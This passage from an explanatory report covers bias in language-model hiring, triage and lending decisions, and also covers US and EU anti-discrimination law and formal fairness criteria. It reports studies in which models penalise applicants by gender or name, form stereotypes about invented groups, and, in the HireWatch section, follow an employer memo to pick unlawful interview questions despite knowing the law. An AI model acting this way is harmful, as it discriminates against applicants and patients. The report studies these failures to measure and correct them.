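The senior role narrowed the overall gender gap for three models but widened it for Llama and Mistral, so describing the recruiter as trained in fairness did not reliably reduce the gap. The role also changed the salary estimates for both genders, and in four of the five models this change was larger than the gender gap. Llama's estimates rose by 7.2% and Mistral's fell by 9.4%, although part of Mistral's senior run used a different setup.

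These estimates favoured men, even though most recent models favour women in yes-or-no screening. One possible reason is that a model asked for a salary predicts what the market would pay, and the market has tended to pay women less. An employer who based offers on such estimates would continue that pay gap.

### Stereotypes formed during the task

Models could have learned associations with names like Emily and Jamal in training. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used invented groups to test whether a model would form stereotypes from scratch.

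The model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a job opening, which can be anything from lawyer to dishwasher, and chooses between four new applicants, one from each village. It then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. In the main version, every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, whatever their village.

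Suppose the model happens to choose a Tufa for the first cleaning job, and the hire does well. If it picks a Tufa again, that hire will probably do well too, and the model keeps choosing Tufas. It never gets any evidence about how workers from the other three villages would have done. Every choice earns 0.9 points on average, so maximizing points gives the model no reason to spread the jobs around.

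The researchers measured the result with an index that rises as villages become tied to particular kinds of work. Random assignment scored 0.25, human players scored 0.84, and frontier models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models tended to segregate the villages more, even though such models do better on standard bias tests, which consist of isolated questions without feedback.

The habit becomes harmful when the groups really do differ. In another version, each village was best at one kind of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. When asked afterwards which village was best at a given kind of job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

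The effect depends heavily on how easy the jobs are. With a 10% success rate, failures led the models to try other villages, and GPT-4o's direct answers fell below the index for random assignment. But when Wu and colleagues used the success rates that GPT-4o itself gave as realistic, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its index went back up to 0.82. In a version about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding their age and education also lowered the index, by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. A real résumé contains far more than a village name, so the effect in actual hiring is probably weaker than in Toma City.

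Telling the models to be fair had a limited effect. Offering a bonus for variety worked much better and brought almost all of them below the random level. This is unsurprising because the bonus rewards what the index measures. The bonus could also reduce the number of successful hires if the groups differed in, for example, education.

This kind of bias requires memory, so it can arise in a hiring agent that keeps a record of its past recruits. It can't arise in a screening model that handles each application separately, because that model gets no feedback to generalise from.

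### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Medicine offers a useful comparison because doctors can say what the right decision was. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They swapped or removed gender markers, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put whole messages in lower case or capitals. They then recorded whether four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or have something like a lab test.

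Gourabathina and colleagues found that altering the message changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often, on average, than rerunning the same message did. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. Extra spaces had a smaller effect, at 6.4 points, but are stronger evidence that irrelevant details change the advice, because a script inserted them and they carry no medical information. Llama 3 8B wrote the colourful versions and might have altered a symptom by mistake.

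MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but the 7-point figure counts changes in both directions. Changes towards less care came to 4.6 points on this question, again above the background rate. In the cases with a clinician's verdict, mistaken changes towards less care came to 4.1 points. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't fall, so other changes must have corrected errors.

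The same formatting fault could also hurt one group more than another. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. It counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the unaltered case. GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time, and the physicians averaged 90.5%. When the cases used colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 10 percentage points.

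Tone may sometimes be a symptom, since a patient who sounds desperate may be in a worse state. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the rewrite. Averaged over four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B's fell by only 1.3, but it was less accurate to begin with. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, which is largely to be expected because the researchers had selected cases in which their majority advice stayed the same.

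In the newer experiment, most models erred towards recommending too much care, and rewrites often made this worse. In the earlier one, the emphasis was on shifts towards too little care. The experiments used different models and different ways of asking, so neither direction looks like a general rule. In both, the advice changed even though the medical facts stayed the same.

### Arbitrary decisions and group harm

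In a lending example from Arcuschin and colleagues, a model approved a $3,064 loan for an applicant with a credit score of 584 who wrote flawless English. It rejected an application with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors. The stated reason was that the credit score was too low.

This pair of results has two possible explanations. The model may penalise poor grammar, which would harm people writing in a second language. Or the decision may have been so close that almost any rewording could have changed it, in which case any applicant could have lost out. Telling these explanations apart requires testing many applications with many rewordings.

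Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used language models to rewrite complaints by American customers of banks and other financial firms in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three systems then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. On 1,000 complaints held out for the final test, complaints in the styles of older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints won money in some styles and not in others.

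Both findings can be true because opposite effects cancel out in a group gap. Suppose 100 complaints are each written once in a formal style and once in a plain one. Three win money only in the formal version and three only in the plain version. The gap between the styles is zero, even though the style determined whether six of the complaints won money.

Some rewrites altered a fact. Two other language models flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the versions they checked. With the flagged versions left out, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed 94% as often as before. The systems' decisions depended much more on the facts than on style. Strengthening or weakening the customer's case changed the outcome at least 49 times as much as the largest style gap.

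Rewriting the text also affects the two problems differently. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one standard style before the decision, GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles shrank by 94%, but individual decisions became no steadier, as far as the test could detect. Each rewrite introduced another new wording, and the decision still depended on wording.

The problem is fairly obvious when a detail works against one group, but it is less obvious that an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. If two equally good applicants are competing for the last interview, something irrelevant has to decide who gets it, and a coin toss would be fair to both. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, but can become one when many institutions rely on the same algorithm.

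Suppose a flaw in the layout of someone's CV gives each employer's system a 1 in 2 chance of rejecting it. If ten employers use systems that err independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same model and it reacts to the flaw in the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 2, and applying to more employers that use that model doesn't lower it.

The coin-toss defence also applies only to close calls. A patient who needed a clinic but was told to stay at home because of stray spaces has grounds for complaint, even if the fault affected men and women equally. So does a well-qualified applicant who loses to a weaker one because of a badly converted file. Both were entitled to a decision based on the facts, and both would struggle to contest the one they got, because the stated reason may differ from the real one, as with the credit score.

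Using a different company's model may not help much either. *Monocultural Biases* compared models from ten providers and found that their hiring biases were correlated. The rate of systemic exclusion, meaning rejection across the market rather than by just one employer, ranged from 12.2% in the least affected demographic group to 21.7% in the most affected.

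## When may a decision change with the employer, and when must it not?

Stray spaces and badly converted files are irrelevant to every job, so they should not affect any employer's decision. Details about the employer are harder to judge because some of them change what the job requires, and a model that ignored them all would screen applicants poorly. US courts have spent about sixty years deciding which differences an employer's needs can justify when the recruiter is human, and their rulings are a useful guide to what a model may do.

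### The same freelancers under sixteen briefs

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured how one model's standards shift with the job. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because it was already in use at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They invented 10,800 profiles of software developers that differed in skills, years of experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, preferred working arrangements, past employers, degree and first name. Each name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man.

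The project briefs all required the same programming skills and at least five years of experience, at €400 a day. They differed in the recruiter's first name, the size of the company, whether the work could be remote and whether it was full-time. Each of these four details had two options, which made 16 briefs. The model rated the chance of hiring from 0 to 10 for every pair of profile and brief, 172,800 in all.

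This is a full factorial design, meaning that every value of each attribute appears with every value of the others. On the real platform, experienced freelancers probably charge more, so a high score might reflect either their experience or their price. In the invented data, each daily rate appears equally often with each level of experience, so the difference in average scores between two rates is the effect of the rate alone. A regression collects these differences into one formula:

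score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here α is the score of a reference profile, a European man who fits the brief in every respect. Each x is 1 if a profile differs from the reference in a particular way and 0 otherwise, and its β is the number of points that difference adds or removes. This sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

| Departure from the reference profile | Effect on the score |
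|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief requires | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the brief requires presence on site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic name | +0.001 (not significant) |

These averages look like the priorities of a sensible recruiter. The researchers tested whether the priorities change with the brief by adding terms of the form λ(m × b), where m marks a mismatch, such as too little experience, and b marks a type of brief, such as one for a remote job. λ measures how much more that mismatch counts against a candidate in that type of brief. If λ is zero, the mismatch counts the same whether or not the brief is of that type.

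Skills, experience and reputation counted for more when the brief was for remote work. This is legitimate tailoring, because a client who can't watch the work has more reason to want proof that the freelancer will deliver it, and that reason applies to any freelancer.

The model penalised inexperience more heavily for large firms than for small ones, which is harder to defend because both kinds of brief asked for five years of experience with the same tools. One could argue that large firms should be stricter because their systems are more complicated to learn, but one could as easily argue that small firms should be stricter because they have nobody to catch a beginner's mistakes. The model also penalised unusual daily rates more for large firms, which surprised the researchers because large firms tend to have more flexible budgets. A large firm that needs more experience can ask for seven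 years instead of five. If it hasn't, the model is adding a requirement based only on the company's size.

The model also rated female and Arabic profiles slightly lower for remote briefs. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that distance makes clients less certain about a freelancer, which amplifies bias. This could explain the change, but it doesn't justify it. A client who is unsure whether someone will deliver has a reason to look more closely at reputation, which the model had already counted. The recruiter's first name had no significant effect on the weights, as one would hope.

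The average effects of names were near zero, but they hid differences in how the model penalized particular weaknesses. An Arabic-named man with a perfect profile scored 0.026 points below his European equivalent. Too little experience lowered his score by 0.071 points less than it lowered the European's, so among inexperienced freelancers he came out 0.045 points ahead. But having no track record lowered his score by 0.068 points more, which put him 0.094 points behind. One point stands for ten percentage points of hiring probability, so the 0.094-point gap is less than one percentage point. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that minority candidates with weaker records face harsher penalties. Their figures support this for a missing track record but not for inexperience, where the penalty was smaller.

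Two further checks suggest that the averages may not hold in other settings. Names affected the results more when the model ranked three profiles together than when it scored them one at a time. When the researchers repeated the scoring with writers of search-engine content, female profiles received significantly lower scores on average.

The design also cannot show whether a requirement excludes more women in practice, because it gives men and women identical records. It can only show whether the model treats the same record differently for men and women. Suppose that women on a platform have completed fewer projects, perhaps because they joined later. Giving more weight to reputation would then reduce the work they get, even if the model applied that weight identically to everyone. US law has separate rules for unequal treatment and unequal effects.

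### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan varied the occupation rather than the client in *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS on 16 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), they assigned each applicant's gender at random, had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and then had models score the résumés. Across all occupations, the gender gap in scores was close to zero.

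Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian trade-press account, lists the models as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

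Even a gap of 2.7% can affect who is selected, because a shortlist has a cutoff. In a simulated selection for the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School remarks that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any one occupation. He thinks earlier experiments disagreed because these opposite gaps cancel out, and this might be part of the reason. Gao and colleagues, for example, found no gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, but their figure is an average over thousands of advertisements and could hide gaps in both directions.

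A model should look for different things in an electrician and a nurse because the jobs have different requirements. The share of women currently in an occupation is not one of those requirements. Antipov reports that models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, which no job requirement can explain.

Some of the disadvantage also came from the writing stage. Models described women more often than men as friendly and willing to take on extra duties, and a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed names and pronouns. An employer could not remove that part of the gap by hiding applicants' names.

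The pattern does not hold everywhere. Most writers of search-engine content on Malt are women, so going by the Bocconi result, female profiles should have an advantage there, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that they were at a disadvantage.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Its rule against disparate treatment forbids employers to refuse to hire someone because of one of these traits. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained "because of" with what is in effect a paired test, under which sex was a cause if changing the person's sex would have changed the employer's decision, even if it was not the only cause. Since 1991, an applicant has been able to establish a violation by showing that the trait was a motivating factor, even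 if other factors also played a part.

Disparate treatment requires intent, though not hostility, and it is unclear how intent applies to software. An employer may not know that its model responds to names. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a maker of screening software, a federal judge in 2024 dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful. Congress later wrote the rule into Title VII. An applicant must show that a particular practice disproportionately excludes one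 group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less exclusionary practice that would serve its purpose.

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state argued that guards needed strength, but it offered no evidence that height and weight measured the strength the job required, and the Court observed that the state could test strength directly. The same objection applies to a model that prefers applicants from famous companies because they are probably competent, if that preference excludes one group more than another.

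Title VII expressly bars employers from using business necessity to defend disparate treatment. If the heavier weight on reputation in the remote briefs excluded more women, the employer could try to show that remote work requires it. But the employer couldn't use that defence for the other change in those briefs, the lower rating for an identical profile with a woman's name.

Decisions can also be unfair to individuals even when the overall results are balanced between groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees had failed a written test for promotion at a disproportionate rate. The state replied that it had promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its White ones. The Court rejected this defence because the statute protects individuals, and those who had failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of others. The same reasoning applies to the Bocconi results,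 because a woman who loses a job as an electrician is not helped when a man loses one as a nurse.

The protection covers majority groups too. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman employed by Ohio's Department of Youth Services, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then lost her post to a gay man. Lower courts rejected her claim because they required majority-group plaintiffs to give extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously abolished that requirement, without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination. Most of the racial gaps found in recent models favour Black applicants, and White applicants harmed by them can sue on the same terms as anyone else.

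Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* notes that the anti-discrimination statutes stayed the same when official guidance from 2022 on AI in hiring disappeared in January 2025. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

### Genuine requirements and customers' preferences

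Title VII has a narrow exception, called a bona fide occupational qualification, for jobs that really require a particular religion, sex or national origin. A film director may consider only women for the role of a queen, and in *Dothard* itself the Court let Alabama hire only men for some guard posts in its exceptionally violent men's prisons. The exception doesn't extend to race or colour.

Employers cannot normally use customers' preferences to justify hiring only one sex. Pan American World Airways used to hire only women as flight attendants and produced evidence that passengers preferred them. In *Diaz v. Pan American* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that this was not enough, because an airline's essential business is safe transport and men could provide it. If customers' preferences were a defence, employers could legally discriminate where customers were most prejudiced. A model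 should therefore not favour one sex because an employer's description mentions a conservative clientele.

Intimate care is the difficult case. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* describes an experiment in which three models chose between equally qualified male and female nurses. In six intimate-care tasks, the researchers also varied the patient's gender. When the patient was changed from a woman to a man, the models switched from the female nurse to the male nurse 57 times and never switched from the male nurse to the female nurse.

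US courts have sometimes accepted patients' privacy as a reason to match staff by sex, so some of these switches might be defensible. Privacy can justify assigning particular tasks by sex, but it would seldom justify hiring only one sex, since a hospital can usually arrange its rota around those tasks. It does not justify matching staff by race. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), a federal appeals court held that an Indiana nursing home had broken the law by honouring a resident's wish to have no Black carers.

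European Union law makes a similar distinction but applies a different test. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. This resembles disparate impact, but a court weighs the aim against the means rather than looking for a business necessity. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, which removes the difficulty of attributing intent to software. Customers' preferences don't justify discrimination any more than they do in the United States. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a client's wish not to deal with an employee wearing an Islamic headscarf was not a genuine occupational requirement.

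### When the employer asks for something unlawful

A careers page may bias a model without anyone intending it, but employers sometimes also ask outright for information they have no right to use. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models pick 25 questions for a job interview from a set of 200. Fifty of the 200 were unlawful under US federal rules, such as "What are your childcare arrangements?" Nine American attorneys checked the classification, and their ratings agreed with it 86.7% of the time for the unlawful questions and 97.7% for the lawful ones.

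The researchers used seven levels of context. The lowest gave only a job title, the next added duties, and the third added working conditions such as heavy lifting or rotating shifts. At these three levels, no model chose more than 6.6% of its questions from the unlawful set. The other four levels each added a memo. One was from a hiring manager curious about the applicant's home life, one was from a senior executive who dismissed the guidelines, one gave a company policy listing areas to assess, and one was from an insurer that wanted medical histories.

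Given only the job duties, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions. With the policy memo added, 63.4% of its questions were unlawful, about 16 of the 25. Random selection would have given 25%, so the model was selecting questions that fit the memo, not just ignoring the law. Under the insurer's memo, 0.6% of GPT-5.4's questions were unlawful, compared with 41.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

Experienced human resources staff did the same task. Their share of unlawful questions rose from 1.20% with job duties to 11.63% with the policy memo, so the pressure affects people too. Half of the models did worse than the humans under the memo. The human groups were small (41 and 36 people).

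Nghiem and colleagues also tried adding instructions to comply with the law. A detailed instruction that named the statutes and the forbidden topics cut the humans' figure under the policy memo to 1.89%. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across the four memos from 36.9% to 1.2%. Quoting the legal texts in full added little for most models, which suggests that they could already apply the rules but followed the memo instead unless instructed otherwise.

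That is more encouraging than the Bocconi result, in which a request for gender neutrality hardly helped. The difference may arise because a model can recognise a question about childcare as forbidden and leave it out more easily than it can remove an influence that never appears in its reasoning.

HireWatch measures whether models obey improper requests more than whether they respond to ordinary employer descriptions, because the policy memo explicitly required them to assess health and family obligations. The law also treats these two topics differently, which the percentages do not reflect. Employers may not ask disability-related questions before making a job offer, while official guidance treats a question about marriage or children as possible evidence of intent to discriminate.

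### Culture fit

Every version of the policy memo also listed something close to culture fit, such as "cultural background and team compatibility". Many employers who would never ask about religion openly ask for culture fit, and they have a reasonable case. For example, a company that settles everything in long written documents will frustrate someone who prefers to talk. In a 2005 review, Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that people whose values matched their employer's were more satisfied and less inclined to leave. They found almost no relation between this match and job performance, which weakens the case for using fit to judge competence.

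Critics object that recruiters tend to see people like themselves as a good fit. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite banks, law firms and consultancies, and reported in 2012 that many looked for shared leisure interests and backgrounds, sometimes giving these more weight than productivity. Someone who grew up without skiing or rowing would be at a disadvantage even if nobody intended to exclude them.

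A language model can turn this vague idea into a number. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, built a screening system on GPT-4o that compares candidates with the company's stated values in seven categories, including work style, communication and ownership. It ranks them by

total = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk,

where every quantity lies between 0 and 1 and the employer chooses β. Take β = 0.7 and no risk penalty. A candidate with 0.80 for technical fit and 0.60 for culture scores 0.74. A technically weaker candidate with 0.75 and 0.80 scores 0.765 and overtakes the first. Whether that is tailoring depends entirely on what the culture score measures.

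Filatova and colleagues themselves call measuring culture fit scientifically and ethically fraught and warn that relying on it too much can produce a homogeneous workforce. They tested the system on 64 applicants by comparing its choices with an experienced recruiter's, which would not reveal a bias that the recruiter shared. The system also treats long employment gaps as a warning sign, which could count against women who have taken time off to raise children. Its video check for professionalism looks for "non-excessive makeup", a standard that in practice applies mostly to women. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), partners at an accounting firm had advised a woman to wear make-up and dress more femininely if she wanted a partnership, and the Supreme Court treated such stereotyping as evidence of sex discrimination.

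The useful part of culture fit can be described as conduct. For example, "writes up decisions so that colleagues in other time zones can follow them" describes something an applicant has or hasn't done, and a reviewer can look for it in the record. "Polished professional style" describes no specific conduct, so a model's score would depend on its assumptions about what such a person looks like. An employer that can't describe a value as conduct has little basis for letting a model score applicants on it.

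### Prestige

A well-known employer attracts many strong applicants and can reasonably set a higher bar than a firm that struggles to fill its posts. But the bar should depend on the number of good applicants per place, and a model reading one résumé isn't given that number. If the model becomes stricter because the prompt mentions Meta, the change is based on a guess. The employer can state the standard instead, and then the company's name should not affect the decision.

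Prestige on the applicant's side is a harder question. A degree from a selective university or a job at a famous company is some evidence of ability, because the institution has already screened the applicant, but it is also evidence that the applicant had the money, contacts or advice to get in. Hoffmann and colleagues found that experience at a large firm added only 0.04 points when the model scored profiles one at a time, though past employers mattered more in rankings. An employer that gives such credentials more weight may have to defend that choice, as Duke Power had to defend its diploma requirement. If a model also gives women less credit than men for the same elite degree, as in the Chinese experiment described earlier, the problem becomes disparate treatment, which the employer cannot defend by pointing to the value of the degree.

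### Stated diversity goals

Suppose an employer's careers page says that the company wants a more diverse workforce, and the model responds by favouring Black and female applicants. One defence of the model is that it did what the employer wanted. Another is that if some applicants faced more obstacles on the way to the same record, the record may understate their ability, and a small correction would make the decision reflect merit more accurately.

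The argument from accuracy is strongest when a model considers each applicant's own circumstances. If an applicant earned good grades while working nights, that is evidence about her, and a model can give her credit for it whatever her name is. A model that gives a bonus to everyone with a Black-sounding name also rewards people who faced no such obstacles, and it doesn't give the same credit to poor White applicants who did.

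A US employer can't lawfully delegate a preference that it has no right to apply itself. It can advertise more widely, drop needless requirements and train its interviewers. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary preferences for underrepresented workers as temporary measures against a marked imbalance. But it has since become much less tolerant of racial preferences, notably in its 2023 ruling on university admissions, and an employer relying on the earlier decisions today would be taking a serious risk. European law leaves more room for such preferences. In 1997, the Court of Justice accepted a German rule that preferred women for promotion over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented, provided that reasons specific to an individual man could override the preference.

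Even where a preference is lawful, a sentence on a careers page is a poor way to introduce it, because someone has to decide how large it should be, whom it covers and when it ends. Models handle these decisions poorly. According to SMC España, telling the models in the Bocconi experiment to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the gap of about 2.7% in the most male-dominated occupations. By default, a model should ignore general statements about diversity when it judges an applicant, and an employer that wants a lawful preference should design one openly.

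### A rule and its weak points

If a decision changes with the employer, the employer should be able to write down the requirement that caused the change and explain why the job needs it. The written requirement should not mention the employer's name or any group of people. Under that requirement, the same record should get the same decision whatever the applicant's name. If the requirement excludes more of one group than of another, the employer should have looked for a less restrictive requirement that would meet the job's needs equally well.

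Under this rule, the heavier weight on reputation in remote briefs is acceptable, subject to that search for a milder alternative. The lower ratings for women and Arab men are unacceptable. The extra strictness of large firms remains unresolved until someone gives a reason for it. The mathematical definitions of fairness that follow make parts of this more precise.

However, the employer writes the requirement and can tailor it to a decision it has already made. A demand for ten years of unbroken experience sounds neutral but may exist mainly to keep out mothers. Courts therefore ask for evidence that a requirement predicts performance, which a small company hiring its third programmer won't have.

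The rule also assumes that an experimenter can change an applicant's group without changing the rest of the record. This is easy when swapping a name but much harder with a line such as "led the women's engineering network for three years", which reveals the applicant's gender and is also good evidence of leadership. Deleting the line removes both. The experimenter could substitute a men's network, but a reader may not consider the two achievements equivalent.

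Title VII also makes an exception for religious organisations, which may prefer members of their own faith. A Catholic school may therefore count an applicant's parish work in a way that a bank may not. A model that treated religion as irrelevant for every employer would be wrong about the school, but one that applied the exception whenever an employer description sounded religious could be wrong about a bank whose founder quotes scripture.

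## Which fairness criteria separate fair from unfair dependence?

An employer that has written down what a job requires still has to decide what should be equal between groups: the share of applicants who get an interview, the share of qualified applicants who get one, or the share of interviewed applicants who would do the job well. Computer scientists have turned each of these into a formal criterion, and a rule that satisfies one often violates another.

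### Three ways to fill 100 interviews

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job at a hospital, which can interview 100 people. The job calls for experience with confidential records, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women have. Among both men and women, three quarters of those with that experience would do the job well, compared with one quarter of those without it.

The hospital could interview everyone with the experience and nobody else. It could interview equal numbers of men and women by taking 50 of the experienced men, all 40 experienced women and 10 women without the experience. Or it could take 52 experienced men, all 40 experienced women and 8 women without the experience, which makes its error rates almost exactly equal. Each cell below gives the share interviewed, men first.

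| Applicants | Experience only | Equal numbers | Equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% | 52% / 48% |
| With the experience | 100% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Without the experience | 0% / 0% | 0% / 17% | 0% / 13% |
| Would do the job well | 82% / 67% | 68% / 72% | 71% / 71% |
| Would do the job badly | 33% / 18% | 28% / 32% | 29% / 29% |

### Equal interview rates

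Demographic parity requires equal interview rates in every employer context c:

P(D = 1 | man, c) = P(D = 1 | woman, c),

where D = 1 means that the applicant gets an interview. Under this criterion a new employer description may change who gets in, for any reason at all, as long as the two rates stay equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it permits too much and also forbids too much. An employer could pick the best men and a random set of women and still comply. An employer with perfect foresight would not comply, because 55 of the men and 45 of the women in the hospital's pool would do the job well.

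Conditional parity compares only applicants with the same qualifications q:

P(D = 1 | man, q, c) = P(D = 1 | woman, q, c) for every q.

Employers may then differ in which qualifications they reward and by how much, as long as each employer rewards them equally in men and women. The rule that uses only experience is the only one that passes.

In a paired test, these two criteria give nearly the same result because both groups have identical résumés. They give different results when an employer monitors its real applicants. Suppose a new employer description moves a model from the experience-only rule to interviewing equal numbers of men and women. Anyone watching the interview rates would see a 20-point gap close, but it would close because the model had started rejecting one in six experienced men and interviewing one in six inexperienced women.

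### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues prefer to compare people with the same outcome. Write T = 1 for an applicant who would do the job well and T = 0 for one who wouldn't. Equalized odds requires

P(D = 1 | man, T = t, c) = P(D = 1 | woman, T = t, c) for t = 0 and t = 1.

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only to people who would do well. An employer with perfect foresight always passes both. Both criteria also adapt to the employer without anyone having to list qualifications, because T represents whether a person would do well in that particular job, and someone who would do well at a hospital might do badly at a games studio.

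Yet the experience-only rule fails, because it finds 82% of the men who would do the job well but only 67% of the women. More of the capable women lack the experience that would identify them. To equalise these rates, the hospital has to treat men and women with the same record differently. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can lead to such "corrective discrimination", and a US employer that applied it in this form would risk a claim of disparate treatment. The criterion is also hard to apply in practice, because an employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them.

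The same paper proves that no test using only group, outcome and score can always distinguish a score that looks like profiling from one that doesn't. It constructs a case of each in which group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution, so any such test gives the same result for both. In the first case, the score combines a real sign of ability with a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the score uses a single feature, such as wealth, that itself determines whether someone repays a loan.

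An auditor can therefore find out whether the model used applicants' names by changing the names and running the model again, but not from a spreadsheet of the applicants' groups, model scores and later performance.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to the same person in another group. For a woman with a given record, the criterion is

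P(D_man = 1 | record, woman) = P(D_woman = 1 | record, woman),

where D_man is the decision she would have received had she been a man, with everything that her gender influenced changed as well. Suppose that career breaks cost 20 of the hospital's female applicants the experience they would have had as men. The experience-only rule rejects those 20 but would interview their male counterparts, so it is counterfactually unfair to them.

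The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only facts that the protected trait doesn't influence, which leaves little of an ordinary résumé. A lottery would also satisfy it, and Kusner and colleagues note that the definition doesn't address how good the predictions are. To improve predictions, they suggest estimating underlying qualities, such as ability, from the record and basing decisions on those. A description of the employer may change how much facts that gender doesn't influence count, but it can't justify counting experience or education that gender has affected, even if the job requires them.

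The criterion shows why deleting the protected trait may not help. In the paper's example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges people of that race. If it also knows the driver's race, it can work out how strongly the colour indicates aggression, and in a simple linear model its prices become fair. A US employer could hardly adopt this remedy, because it would have to use race in the decision.

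A paired résumé test changes the name and keeps the experience, whereas counterfactual fairness also changes any experience the trait influenced. The hospital's experience-only rule would therefore pass every name swap and still fail Kusner's criterion. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, overstates the match when it says that counterfactual fairness maps almost directly onto paired résumés.

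### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of the trait as unfair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) count only the influences that someone has judged unfair. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They consider that influence of gender acceptable, but not a penalty for being a woman.

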